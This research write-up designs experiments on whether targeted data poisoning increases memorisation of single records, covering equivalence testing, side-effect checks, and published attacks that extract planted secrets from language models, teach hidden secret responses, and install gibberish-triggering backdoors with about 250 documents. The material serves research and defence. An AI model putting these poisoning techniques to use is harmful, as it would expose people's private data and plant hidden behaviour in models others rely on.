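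If the label counts show a large gain but the AUC does not rise, the experimenter should suspect the calibration or the fitted curves before reporting the result. Some poisoned networks may give the correct label while others give the wrong one, and a single bell curve fits two such groups badly. A plot of the raw confidences for a few targets will show the split.

The counts themselves are worth publishing in full. For 250 targets and five groups, each with in-models and out-models, they fit in a table of 2,500 rows.

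## Checking that the rest of the model is unharmed

A rise in the target's memorisation score supports the claim only if the poisoned networks still do as well as clean ones on everything else. In Shafahi and colleagues' dog-and-fish experiment, poisoning lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points, which meant about 40% more errors because the clean classifier made so few. They still concluded that their attacks did not degrade results on other examples, and papers on targeted poisoning tend to treat this as settled.

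### Why a non-significant difference proves little

In a standard significance test, the experimenter assumes that poisoning has no effect and rejects that assumption only if the measured difference would be unlikely under it. With few networks, a real loss of accuracy can easily fail to reach significance, and training fewer makes this more likely. Suppose an experimenter trains three clean networks that average 92.0% and three poisoned ones that average 91.6%, and accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.05 points to a loss of 0.85.

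Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examined a comparison of two training methods with two runs per method. The methods' average AUCs differed by only 0.006, within the 0.01 margin for calling them equivalent. But even if the methods had been identical, two runs per method would have given only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. Raising that chance to 80% would have required 12 runs per method.

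### Testing for equivalence

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that poisoning changes accuracy by at least a chosen margin, and we conclude that accuracy is intact only if the data rule this out. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) describes two one-sided tests as perhaps the most widely used procedure. One tests against a loss as large as the margin, and the other against a gain that large. Both tests are significant at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies inside the margins. The decision rule for the poisoning test uses 95% intervals, which is slightly stricter. Only a loss counts against the claim, but a large gain would suggest that the two groups differ in something besides the poisons.

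This example uses a margin of 0.2 points, which is stricter than the half point in the decision rule. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across seeds and each group has 48 networks, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 × √(2/48), or about 0.04 points. The 90% interval then extends about 0.07 points either side of the measured difference, so the poisoned networks pass if their average accuracy is within 0.13 points of the clean networks' average. They would almost always pass if poisoning did not affect accuracy, and about 79% of the time if it lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

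Under Knopov and Shvai's formula, each group needs about 17 × (σ/δ)² networks for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when there is no true difference, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the margin. If σ is 0.2 points, shrinking the margin from 0.2 to 0.1 points raises the number of networks per group from about 17 to about 68.

| Margin in points | Same margin in test images out of 10,000 | Networks per group |
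|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 69 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 275 |

The formula gives three networks for the first row, but Knopov and Shvai found it unreliable for fewer than five networks and advise rounding up. They also warn against estimating σ from a few runs, because experiments sized from a pilot of five runs per group confirmed equivalence only 60% to 66% of the time instead of 80%. The poisoning test avoids this problem because its main stage includes 128 clean networks, enough to estimate σ well.

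It matters that the margin is fixed in advance, because choosing it afterwards can let someone choose the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models that differed in how they route text through the network. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the models' loss, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

Liu and colleagues describe accuracy as statistically unchanged. They trained 96 clean networks and 48 for each kind of added record. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across seeds, that is enough to estimate the difference in mean accuracy with a standard error of about 0.035 points. They did not publish a confidence interval for this difference, which would have shown how large a loss the data excluded.

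### How much identical training runs differ

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), which used 500 seeds, accuracies near 90.5% were as common as accuracies near 91.0%. So if one clean network and one poisoned network differ by half a point or not at all, the comparison doesn't show whether poisoning lowered accuracy.

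Most of this variation comes from ambiguous images. Whether a run classifies one of them correctly is close to random and independent of its results on the others. One test image in Jordan's experiment was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. Both were classified correctly in 21.83% of runs, almost exactly the 21.97% expected if the two results were independent. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of new images would vary by only 0.033 percentage points between seeds.

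Counting the answers that change after poisoning is a poor test of side effects, because many answers differ between training runs anyway. Jordan cites earlier findings that two networks trained identically disagree on about as many images as either gets wrong. At 94.42% accuracy, that is roughly 560 of the 10,000 test images, even without poisoning. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) also warns that networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ substantially. Using the same seed for the clean and poisoned networks does not solve the problem, because changing a single bit of the starting weights can produce as much disagreement as changing the seed.

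The size of the test set also limits how precisely we can measure one network's accuracy. For a network with 92% accuracy on 10,000 images, the sampling error is √(0.92 × 0.08/10,000), or about 0.27 points, which is larger than the 0.2-point margin. This error comes from the choice of test images, so training more networks does not reduce it.

Much of the sampling error cancels when clean and poisoned networks classify the same images. In Knopov and Shvai's study of networks that judge whether film reviews are positive, all 25 networks classified 82% of the reviews correctly, so their accuracies differed by less than the sampling formula suggests. Including the sampling error would have raised the required number of runs from 5 to 20 per group. But the conclusion then applies only to that test set. If the set contains few images like the target, lower accuracy on such images will hardly affect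 the result.

### From 250 targets to one

In Tramèr and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell by four points with 250 simultaneous targets. On 10,000 test images, that is 400 extra errors, or 1.6 per target if the effects simply add. Each target would then lower accuracy by 0.016 points, about a twelfth of the 0.2-point margin. Measuring a drop that small would be impractical, because confirming a margin of 0.016 points would take about 2,700 networks per group.

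But the drops in accuracy from individual targets may not simply add together. The first few contradictions might disturb training more than later ones. If the total drop grew with the square root of the number of targets, one target would lower accuracy by 0.25 points, more than the 0.2-point margin. If it grew with the square of that number, as the theory of smooth training objectives suggests for small shares of poisoned data, one target would lower accuracy by less than 0.0001 points. Interference between similar targets could also change the total drop.

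Training another group with only 50 of the 250 targets poisoned would distinguish these possibilities. Accuracy would fall by about 0.8 points if the losses from individual targets add up, 1.8 points under the square-root rule and 0.16 points under the square rule. A standard error of 0.04 points is small enough to tell these apart.

The average number of errors caused per target could also hide large differences between targets. If ten targets in crowded regions caused all 400 errors, each of them caused 40 and the other 240 targets caused none. The single-target runs would show this, because each target has eight poisoned networks to compare with the 64 clean ones. With accuracy varying by 0.2 points between seeds, the standard error for one target is about 0.08 points, which is small enough to test each target against the half-point margin.

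### Damage that overall accuracy hides

Research on poisoning whole subgroups provides the clearest measurements of side effects. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an adversary who wants a classifier to fail on one kind of input and work normally on the rest. They define two quantities:

- Target damage = error rate of the poisoned model inside the subgroup − error rate of the clean model there
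- Collateral damage = error rate of the poisoned model outside the subgroup − error rate of the clean model there

In a targeted attack, the subgroup contains a single example. To find subgroups, the researchers divided each dataset into 100 clusters of inputs that a trained network represents similarly. They then poisoned one cluster at a time with inputs from that cluster, all given the same wrong label. The table gives averages for the five worst-hit clusters with as many poisons as cluster members, roughly 40 to 180.

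| Data | Network | Target damage (points) | Collateral damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small, trained from scratch | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, all layers trained | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Adult (census-style records) | Small, trained from scratch | 34.3 | 1.4 |
| UTKFace (photographs of faces) | VGG-16, last layer trained | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace | VGG-16, all layers trained | 38.5 | 2.9 |
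| IMDB (film reviews) | BERT, last layers trained | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| IMDB | BERT, all layers trained | 12.9 | 0.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the collateral damage exceeds the half-point margin, though an attack on one image would need far fewer poisoned images. The target damage, a 61.6-point fall in accuracy within a cluster, lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.6 points because a cluster holds about 1% of the images.

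Jagielski and colleagues used poisoning to reduce accuracy on the Adult data from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women whose education ended with high school. They considered only groups of 10 to 100 records in a dataset of nearly 49,000. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) confirmed with stronger attacks that subgroups differ in how easily poisons affect them, so checking one or two groups is not enough.

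### What to check besides overall accuracy

The following checks compare poisoned and clean networks in the single-target runs, except for the last, which needs its own runs. The margins for overall accuracy and for the target's neighbours come from the decision rule. The other margins are suggestions, which an experimenter could change before the experiment starts.

| Check | What to measure | Margin |
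|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Accuracy on the 100 test images of the target's class most like the target | 2 points |
| Neighbours across the boundary | Accuracy on the 100 test images of the adversary's class most like the target | 2 points |
| The two classes | Accuracy on all 1,000 test images of each class, and how often other images receive the adversary's label | 1 point |
| Altered versions of the target | How often flipped, cropped or shifted copies receive the adversary's label | None, since this is part of the attack's effect |
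| Rare subgroups | The largest fall in accuracy among 100 clusters of test images | The largest fall between two groups of clean networks |
| Calibration | The gap between average confidence and accuracy, overall and among the neighbours | 1 point |
| Memorisation of bystanders | The change in memorisation score of training images near the target | 0.1 |

Accuracy varies more between seeds on a small group of images than on the whole test set. If errors are independent, as Jordan found, a standard deviation of 0.15 points on 10,000 images becomes about 1.5 points on 100 images of average difficulty. With eight poisoned networks and 64 clean ones, the standard error for one target's neighbours would be about 0.6 points. Averaged over 32 targets whose neighbours do not overlap, it would be about 0.1 points, plus any variation from real differences between targets. The two-point margin can therefore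 be tested without extra runs.

Behaviour around a single input can vary even more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often small changes to an input could be proven not to change its label. The standard deviation of this rate across ten seeds was 28.8%, compared with 0.1% for the accuracy of ImageNet networks in an earlier study. Clean networks may therefore disagree about altered versions of the target, and the experimenter needs to measure how much before attributing any change to the poisons.

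The largest fall among 100 clusters will look alarming by chance alone, so the table compares it with the largest fall between two groups of clean networks. These groups should be the same sizes as those in the real comparison, because smaller groups produce larger chance differences.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right about 90% of the time when it gives answers with 90% confidence. Poisons could make a network less confident about the target's neighbours without changing the labels it predicts for them. Its accuracy would stay the same, but the lower confidence would matter to anyone who uses it to decide which answers a person should review.

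Averages can also hide occasional failures. If poisoning made one network in 50 lose eight points of accuracy and left the rest unharmed, the average loss would be only 0.16 points. To check for this, Jordan provides a method in which the experimenter takes each test image's error rate e across the poisoned networks, adds up e(1 − e) over all n images and divides by n². This gives the variance in accuracy that would be expected if errors on different images were independent. If the measured variance is considerably larger, some networks are worse than others overall, and the experimenter should inspect the least accurate ones.

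Checking the memorisation of bystanders requires training some networks without them. Poisoning may cause networks that don't train on an image near the target to mislabel it, while every network that does train on it still labels it correctly. Accuracy on that image would look unharmed, but its memorisation score would have risen, and so would the risk that someone could detect that it was in the training set. Liu and colleagues checked only randomly chosen bystanders.

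One suitable experiment uses eight dissimilar targets and the ten training images closest to each. The experimenter trains 64 networks with all eight targets' poisons and 64 without any, using an independent coin flip to decide whether each network's training set includes each of the 80 neighbours. If the errors in the neighbours' scores were independent, the standard error of the average change in those scores would be at most about 0.02. Leaving out some neighbours may itself raise the scores of the others, but equally in both groups.

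### Is perfect selectivity possible?

It may be impossible for an attack to change one answer and nothing else, because a network recognises similar inputs by the same features. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) describes targeted poisons as causing collisions between features in a small region, which lead to errors on a small subset of test images. Jagielski and colleagues found indirect evidence that poisons that push one image towards a wrong label also help to push similar images. When they used gradient matching against 30 images at once, it changed 13.4% of the answers if the images came from one cluster and 7.2% if they were random members of one class.

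Poisoning cannot change a network's confidence on the target alone. Confidence varies continuously with the input, so it also changes on inputs that differ from the target by a tiny amount in one pixel. But few of those inputs are photographs that anyone will ever take. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) illustrates a targeted attack as a bulge in the boundary between parrots and dogs that captures one dog, while the classifier still gets almost all the others right. Side effects matter only if the bulge contains other real images, and there could be far too few of these for a user to care about.

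Larger networks might be able to confine the damage to a smaller region around the target. On CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues nearly doubled the target damage when they moved from a small network to VGG-16, while collateral damage stayed about the same. They suggest that larger models may learn boundaries more specific to each subgroup. On face data, however, training all of VGG-16 instead of only its last layer tripled the target damage but raised collateral damage almost tenfold.

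They also prove that if a learner makes a separate decision for each of k subgroups, some set of at most n/k poisons, where n is the number of training records, is more likely than not to change its decision on a subgroup. The change affects every example in that subgroup and none outside it. If networks behave like this, the selectivity of an attack depends on how finely they divide the data around the target. An isolated target could be a subgroup of its own, but changing the decision on a typical target would also change it for many other examples.

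An adversary can also try to reduce the side effects. Suciu and colleagues' attack discards any poisoned example that does too much harm to other examples, then checks the combined effect of the rest. Mislabelled copies leave less room for such selection, because the adversary can vary only the wrong label and the number of copies.

The experimenter should decide between the objection and the reply by measuring side effects only for targets whose memorisation scores rose by more than 0.25, at the dose that produced the rise. Including failed attacks would make poisoning look more selective than it is, since poisons that do nothing to the target probably do little to its neighbours. Some targets may pass the threshold by luck, so the experimenter can select targets in the main test and measure the damage in new single-target runs.

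If the whole confidence interval for the accuracy loss on these targets' neighbours is below two points, and the other checks also pass, the side effects are too small to matter by the standard set in advance. If the neighbours lose more than two points at every dose that raises the score enough, the objection holds for that network, dataset and kind of poison. The result may also depend on the target. Plotting the accuracy loss on each target's neighbours against the target's average similarity to them would show whether a selective attack works only on isolated targets.

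The experimenter should also report results for the ten nearest images separately. A two-point margin on 100 images would allow the network to misclassify two more of them, and if the objection is right, accuracy will fall most on the nearest ones.

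## Running the test on language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the preceding text. It trains on unlabelled documents, so the closest equivalent of a record's label is the text that follows a given opening. In a staff directory, the opening might be "Dana Orlov's door code is" and the continuation "507218". This continuation has a million possible values instead of ten classes, a model can get part of it right, and a corpus can contain the same opening with several different continuations. An experimenter therefore has to choose a new measure of memorisation and cannot assume that poisons that work on images will work on text.

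### Three definitions of memorised text

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) adapted Feldman's score to documents. It replaced the chance of a correct label with per-token accuracy, the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates this definition.

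To estimate counterfactual memorisation, Zhang and colleagues took about two million documents from each of three collections and trained 400 small models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. In the news collection, a press release in capital letters scored 0.65, a report about a suspended student 0.28, and a templated notice about stock options 0.04. The average score in each collection should equal the gap between training and validation accuracy, which was 16 to 17 percentage points in all three. The gap was large partly because the models were trained for 60 passes over their data and began to overfit after about five. Modern models are usually trained with fewer passes over much larger datasets.

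Under a second definition, a model has memorised a text if someone can get the model to produce it. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) call a training text extractable if some prompt makes the model produce it, and discoverable if the model produces it when prompted with the words that preceded it in the training data. Neither test compares the model with one trained without the text.

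Tramèr and colleagues used a third measure, exposure, which suits secrets drawn at random from a known set. The experimenter ranks every possible value by the model's confidence in it. Then

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

For a six-digit secret, exposure ranges from 0 bits, when the model ranks the secret last, to 19.9 bits, when the model ranks it first. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. If a randomly chosen secret was not in the training data, its rank is random and its exposure averages 1/ln 2, or about 1.4 bits.

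These definitions differ most on repeated text. The stock-options notice scored near zero because an out-model could learn its wording from similar notices in the collection that had a different company and date. Zhang and colleagues found that, across their data, documents with more near-duplicates had lower scores. Yet earlier extraction attacks recovered mostly near-duplicates. Documents that are very hard to predict also score low, because even in-models fail to learn them.

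### The training task matters more than the medium

In image classifiers, near-duplicates of a target nearly erase the effect of its own record. Liu and colleagues tested whether text behaves differently because it is text or because language models have a different training task. They used GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and items from AG-News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic. Using their four-world design, they trained 64 models to name an item's topic and 64 to predict its next word. Both tasks used the same targets and the same eight paraphrases of each target, which kept its facts but shared almost no five-word sequences with it.

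| Measurement | Topic classification | Next-word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for the exact item, without paraphrases | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| AUC for the exact item, with paraphrases in every training set | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Share of the item's standardised effect that remained | 27% | 86% |
| AUC for the presence of the paraphrases, with the item left out | 0.62 | 0.89 |

With the paraphrases present, the exact item was almost undetectable in the classifiers and fully detectable in the next-word models. The two AUCs exaggerate the contrast, because the item was hard to detect in the classifiers even without paraphrases. The share of the effect that remained is a fairer comparison, and its confidence intervals are still far apart (19% to 36% for the classifiers and 82% to 89% for the next-word models). The paraphrases lowered the item's raw effect on the model's score by about 2.5 in both tasks.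 Liu and colleagues attribute this to a floor on the loss, which can hardly fall further once a next-word model has memorised an item.

Exact copies don't erase the effect in next-word models. When the training set already contained eight copies of a Wikipedia passage, adding one more still gave a membership advantage of 0.74, compared with 0.03 for images with eight near-duplicates. More copies do weaken the effect. For passages with close but inexact copies, the advantage fell from 0.81 with two copies to 0.39 with sixteen.

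This is compatible with the low scores of repeated documents because the two findings measure different things. With eight related passages present, also including the target lowered the loss by an average of 0.08 per token, which raises the probability of each correct token by about 8%, for example from 50% to 54%. Over a whole passage, a change that small is easy to detect, but it rarely alters the model's first choice, so per-token accuracy hardly changes.

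The image results are therefore a reasonable first guess for a text classifier such as a spam filter, but not for a next-word model, even when the poisons have wrong answers. Mislabelled copies made CIFAR-10 records easier to detect, whereas texts that opened like the target and continued differently changed membership advantage by −0.09 in language models trained from scratch and by 0.00 in fine-tuned ones. Two copies of an image with different labels contradict each other completely, but two texts with the same opening conflict only at the first token where they differ, because after that the model predicts from different contexts.

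### Secrets reverse the arithmetic

For an ordinary photograph, poisons can raise the memorisation score only by making out-models worse. But out-models have almost no chance of producing a random secret, with or without poisons, so poisons can raise its score only by making in-models more likely to produce it, not by making the model worse at the target.

In 2022, Tramèr and colleagues reported that poisoning made secrets easier to extract from small versions of GPT-2. They trained the models on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text containing inserted six-digit secrets, each after an opening of 125 tokens. Without poisoning, an attacker who compared the target model with others trained without the secrets got an average exposure of 7.4 bits. Adding 64 copies of the opening with a wrong continuation raised this to 9.2 bits. When the attacker could choose the opening, and picked one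 unlike the rest of the data, exposure reached 11.4 bits. Compared with no poisoning, the median number of guesses fell from 9,018 to 230, and the share of secrets that took at most 100 guesses rose from 10% to 42%.

The drop to 230 guesses depends on both advantages. The wrong continuations alone added 1.8 bits, which cuts the number of guesses by a factor of about 3.5. Choosing what a victim writes just before a secret requires more control than adding records to a training set. An adversary who knew only the last part of the opening could still raise exposure if that part was longer than eight tokens.

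Exposure also depends on the secret's rank among the candidates, not on its probability. A model trained 64 times on an opening with the same wrong continuation will probably complete it that way, even if the true secret ranks high among the remaining possibilities. As with the poisoned picture of a ship, a record can become easier to detect even when the model almost never gives the right answer. These results therefore show that poisoning helped an attacker who could rank every candidate, but not that the model became more likely to write the secret.

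### When other people's data makes a record extractable

Borkar and colleagues inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a bankrupt company's messages, into Wikipedia text, using each address once. They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The first copy's training set contained 10% of the addresses, the second contained those and another 10%, and so on. They gave each model the same 25,000 prompts, none written to elicit a particular address, and counted the email addresses in its output.

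Adding addresses to the training set made the earlier ones easier to extract. The model trained on all the addresses produced up to about 7.5 times as many of the first 10% as the model trained on only that 10%. In 41 of 45 comparisons between a smaller and a larger training set, the model trained on more addresses produced more of those in both sets. The reported p-value, below 10⁻⁸, overstates the certainty because its calculation assumes the 45 comparisons are independent, although they share ten models. The effect appeared when the models sampled each word from the 40 most likely.

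A related experiment suggests that later training on text that shares names with an address can make that address extractable. The researchers found 177 addresses that were not extractable just after the model had trained on them but became extractable after it had trained on other text. When they removed the later text that shared names with those addresses and repeated that stage of training, only ten of the 177 were still extractable.

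That result also has another possible explanation. An address usually consists of a first name, a last name and a company's domain, so a model that has seen enough of these pieces might assemble an address it never trained on. The extra data would then have improved the model's guesses (a fit gain) without making the address's own record matter more (a memorisation gain). Because the training sets are nested, this can be tested by counting how often each model produces addresses that appear only in sets larger than its own. If models produce unseen addresses more often as the training set grows, guessing explains part of the increase.

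Nobody chose the added addresses to expose a particular person, so the experiment shows a side effect of ordinary data, not an attack on one record. Still, it shows that added text can strongly affect other records, and that an experimenter should look for this effect among records that share words with the target.

### Control of training compared with added data

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* reports the strongest results on secrets that the adversary has never seen. It tests nine language models, ranging from 82 million to 13 billion parameters, on 100 secrets, such as invented social security numbers, that the experimenters put in the training data. The adversary knows the format of the records and the text before each secret. The attack aims to make similar but wrong numbers less likely, so that the real number, which the model learns from the victim's own record, stands out.

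In one version, the adversary controls the training objective and can make training raise the loss on the wrong numbers instead of lowering it. In the other, the adversary can only add data, and uses a similar model to prepare poisons that have much the same effect under ordinary training. The table shows, for five of the nine models, the share of secrets to which each model assigned a probability above 0.5.

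| Model | No poisoning | Control of the objective | Added data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Pythia (160 million) | 0% | 100% | 64% |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 1% | 100% | 76% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0% | 99% | 98% |

Only the last column applies to an adversary who adds points to a training set. Its values range from 54% to 100% across the nine models, although the introduction gives a single figure of 86%. In a third, intermediate setting, several parties train a shared model, and one of them controls its own part of the training. In that setting, 83% to 100% of the secrets passed the same threshold.

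These figures are probabilities of the secret itself, so they come closer to the memorisation score than exposure does, which is based on ranks. The attack used many more poisons than the attack on images. About 100 poisons per secret worked best, 50 had little effect, and 500 or 1,000 worked less well than 100, so here too an adversary can add too many. The models also made 20 passes over their training data.

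The comparison models were trained on the secrets without the poisons. The paper reports no results for models trained on the poisons without the secrets, which would be needed to measure p_out. For a random nine-digit number, p_out should be practically zero, but only if the poisons carry no information about the number. The random wrong numbers in the paper's example would meet this condition, but its formal definition draws the poisons from numbers that differ from the secret in a few digits. An adversary who doesn't know the secret could not choose such numbers, and a model trained on them might infer the secret from what they have in common.

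The clean baseline is also uncertain. Without poisoning, GPT-2 Small assigned the same secret a probability of 0.07 in one experiment and 0.002 to 0.003 in others. Whatever caused the difference, each condition needs more than one run.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* describes benchmark performance as preserved. On six standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, the average for GPT-2 Medium rose by 1.9 points after data poisoning, while the averages for the two Llama 2 models fell by between 1.5 and 2 points. On one test of science questions, the larger Llama 2 fell from 50.3% to 45.3% and GPT-2 Medium rose from 30.6% to 35.5%. Changes of this size in both directions suggest that scores vary widely between runs, which would hide a real loss of a point or two. The poisoning targeted 100 secrets together, so the figures are also weak evidence of how much targeting one would lower accuracy.

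### Learning a secret that no document contains

A model can also learn a continuation that never appears in its training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) extended to text the gradient matching they had used to mark image datasets. A dataset's owner invents a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, then adds other texts that together affect training much as the secret pair would. The researchers trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. The added texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and the largest model learned four secret responses so well that the probability of such a result by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

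That number measures how certain the owner can be that a model was trained on the dataset, not how reliably the model recites the response. As with the image keys, a token counts as correct if it is among the model's most likely tokens, here up to the top 20 in a vocabulary of about 49,000. Inserting the secret pair directly worked better than the indirect poisons, which were also easy to remove because a standard quality filter rated all of them as low-quality text.

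Poisoning did not noticeably lower benchmark accuracy, with every poisoned model averaging within half a point of the clean model of the same size across six tests. One of the six, MMLU, could not have revealed any damage because the clean models scored about 24%, and guessing among its four options gives 25%. On another test, scores for the middle-sized model fell by up to 2.4 points. Bouaziz and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between random seeds, so the comparison may be unable to detect differences smaller than half a point.

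This is a fit gain, in the terms used for images, because models that never trained on the secret pair became likely to produce its response. The experiment involved no victim's record, so it does not show whether such poisons could make a model depend more on someone else's text.

### Poison counts and model size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* is the best evidence on how the number of poisoned documents needed changes with model size. It covers 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents trained the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

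This finding is about triggers, and the dose may be different for single records. A trigger phrase appears only in the poisons, so extra clean text doesn't contradict them. An ordinary record resembles others in the corpus, and a larger corpus will usually contain more similar records. If these support the record's true continuation, as neighbouring images do in kernel regression, the dose for a predictable record could grow with the corpus, unlike the dose for a trigger. A random secret has no such support, so its dose might behave more like a trigger's.

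### Adapting the test

The text version of the test needs targets with unpredictable continuations, to test whether poisons can make in-models better, and targets with predictable continuations, to test whether poisons can make out-models worse while in-models stay right. The experimenter can invent both kinds, which ensures that no existing document contains them. The unpredictable target is a random six-digit code after a made-up name. The predictable target follows a rule that models can learn from the rest of the data. For example, a fictional staff list might give everyone in a department the same office, so that an out-model can work out a new employee's office from the department.

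As with images, a coin flip decides whether each training set contains a given target, and the control groups are the same. The poisons repeat the target's opening with one wrong continuation. The doses should include 64 poisons as well as the smaller doses, because published text attacks used between 64 and 100 per secret.

The experimenter should repeat each target in the training data until clean in-models give the right code perhaps 10% to 30% of the time. A small model may learn nothing from a single mention of a code, while a model trained on too many repetitions will give it without any poisons. In either case, the experiment would be unlikely to show a gain from poisoning. The experimenter should include or exclude all repetitions of a target together.

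In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) released pairs of open models, one trained on a standard corpus and the other on the same corpus with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted. They found that models memorise sensitive text less when the corpus is larger, and that they can forget text that appears only early in training. A test should therefore spread copies of the targets and the poisons at random over the whole training run, in the same way in every group.

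Training small models from scratch is feasible. Bouaziz and colleagues trained a model with 135 million parameters on 5 billion tokens in 8 hours on one graphics processor. A pilot that trained 32 models at each dose of 0, 4, 16 and 64 poisons would take about 1,000 processor-hours, or a little over five days on eight processors. With 100 targets of each kind and independent errors, the standard error of the average memorisation gain would be at most 0.025.

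The main measurement is how often a model's most likely continuation exactly matches the correct one. This corresponds to counting correct labels, so the threshold of 0.25 for memorisation gain can stay the same. For random codes, the experimenter could decide in advance to drop the requirement that in-models be right more than half the time, since a gain there already means that in-models have improved. Exposure and loss should be reported alongside the main measurement to show influence that does not change the model's answer.

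Benchmarks can detect damage only if clean models score well above chance on them, and few small models do so on difficult tests. Loss on held-out text is more useful for small models. Clean models should train on the same number of tokens as poisoned ones, with ordinary text in place of the poisons, and the experimenter should compare the two groups with an equivalence test over many seeds. To look for local damage, the experimenter should test prompts about other people in the same fictional department and prompts whose openings differ from the target's by a word or two. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports a similar check, in which phrases resembling the trigger did not set off the backdoor.

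Several kinds of contamination could spoil the result:

- **The secret has leaked.** Out-models should have an average exposure of about 1.4 bits on the codes, with or without poisons. A clearly higher figure means that the code or its digits reached them some other way.
- **Deduplication has removed the copies.** Many text pipelines delete repeated passages, so the experimenter should count the targets and poisons in the final training files.
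- **The corpus contains benchmark questions.** Every group shares this problem, so it does not favour either side, but a model that recites answers could hide a loss of ability. Questions that share long runs of words with the corpus should come out of the benchmark.
- **A pretrained model already knows the target.** This matters if the experimenter fine-tunes a public model on real text. Borkar and colleagues queried their base models first to make sure they did not already produce the addresses. Related news stories or web pages can still mislead a membership test, so invented targets are safer.

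If the pilot shows a gain, the next step is to repeat it at 360 million parameters, first with the same dose and then with a new dose search. This takes about 32 processor-hours per model. Training both sizes on the same text would separate the effect of model size from that of the corpus. A further run with more clean text would test whether a larger corpus raises the number of poisons needed for the staff-list offices, which have many related examples in the data, but not for the random codes.

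## Testing the explanation by limiting a record's influence

If mislabelled copies work by making the target's own record decisive, they should work less well when training limits how much any single record can change the model. Several defences against poisoning set such a limit, so researchers can also use them to test the explanation.

A severe enough limit on a record's influence would remove the memorisation gain whatever its cause, because the gain is by definition extra influence from one record. Moderate limits are more informative because they mainly restrain records with unusually large influence on the model, and the explanation implies that poisoning turns the target's record into one of these. In the worked kernel regression example, a single mislabelled copy raises the weight of the target's record from 0.17 to 9.2.

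### Clipping the loss

When a network gives an example's label a confidence of p, its cross-entropy loss on that example is −ln p. Tramèr and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 attack on networks trained with a limit C on the loss of each example. With C = 1, membership inference without poisons worked almost as well as it did without the limit. One mislabelled copy per target still helped the adversary, but more than one was counterproductive at low false-positive rates. The copies pushed the networks' confidence in the correct label very low, but the target's record no longer clearly separated in-models from out-models.

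With m mislabelled copies, a completely flexible in-model would give the correct label a confidence of 1/(m + 1), which may explain why the second copy made the difference.

| Mislabelled copies | Confidence in the correct label | Loss on the target's record | Loss on each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 11% | 2.20 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 6% | 2.83 | 0.06 |

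A limit of 1 has no effect on the record when there is one copy, but reduces its influence when there are two or more. It never affects the copies, because the network fits them well. This calculation applies only to the end of training. At the start, every example has a loss of about 2.3, so the limit reduces the influence of them all.

With C = 0.001, membership inference without poisons fell nearly to chance, and test accuracy fell from 91% to 87%. Poisoning could still as much as triple the detection rate, but from a very low starting point. A limit this low restrains every example to which the network assigns less than 99.9% confidence, so it no longer singles out the target's record.

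Clipping at C = 1 had no effect on the untargeted attack, where half of the training images have the adversary's label. This fits the explanation if about as many mislabelled images as correctly labelled ones influence the model's prediction for each honest image. The honest image's loss would then be near 0.69, below the limit.

These experiments measured detection. An experimenter could test the memorisation score by clipping the loss on the target's record alone. Out-models are not trained on that record, so p_out cannot change and any fall in the gain must come from in-models. With one mislabelled copy, the limit has to be well below 0.69 to have any effect. If in-models still gave the correct label as often as before, the record's strong influence would not decide the label, and the explanation would be wrong.

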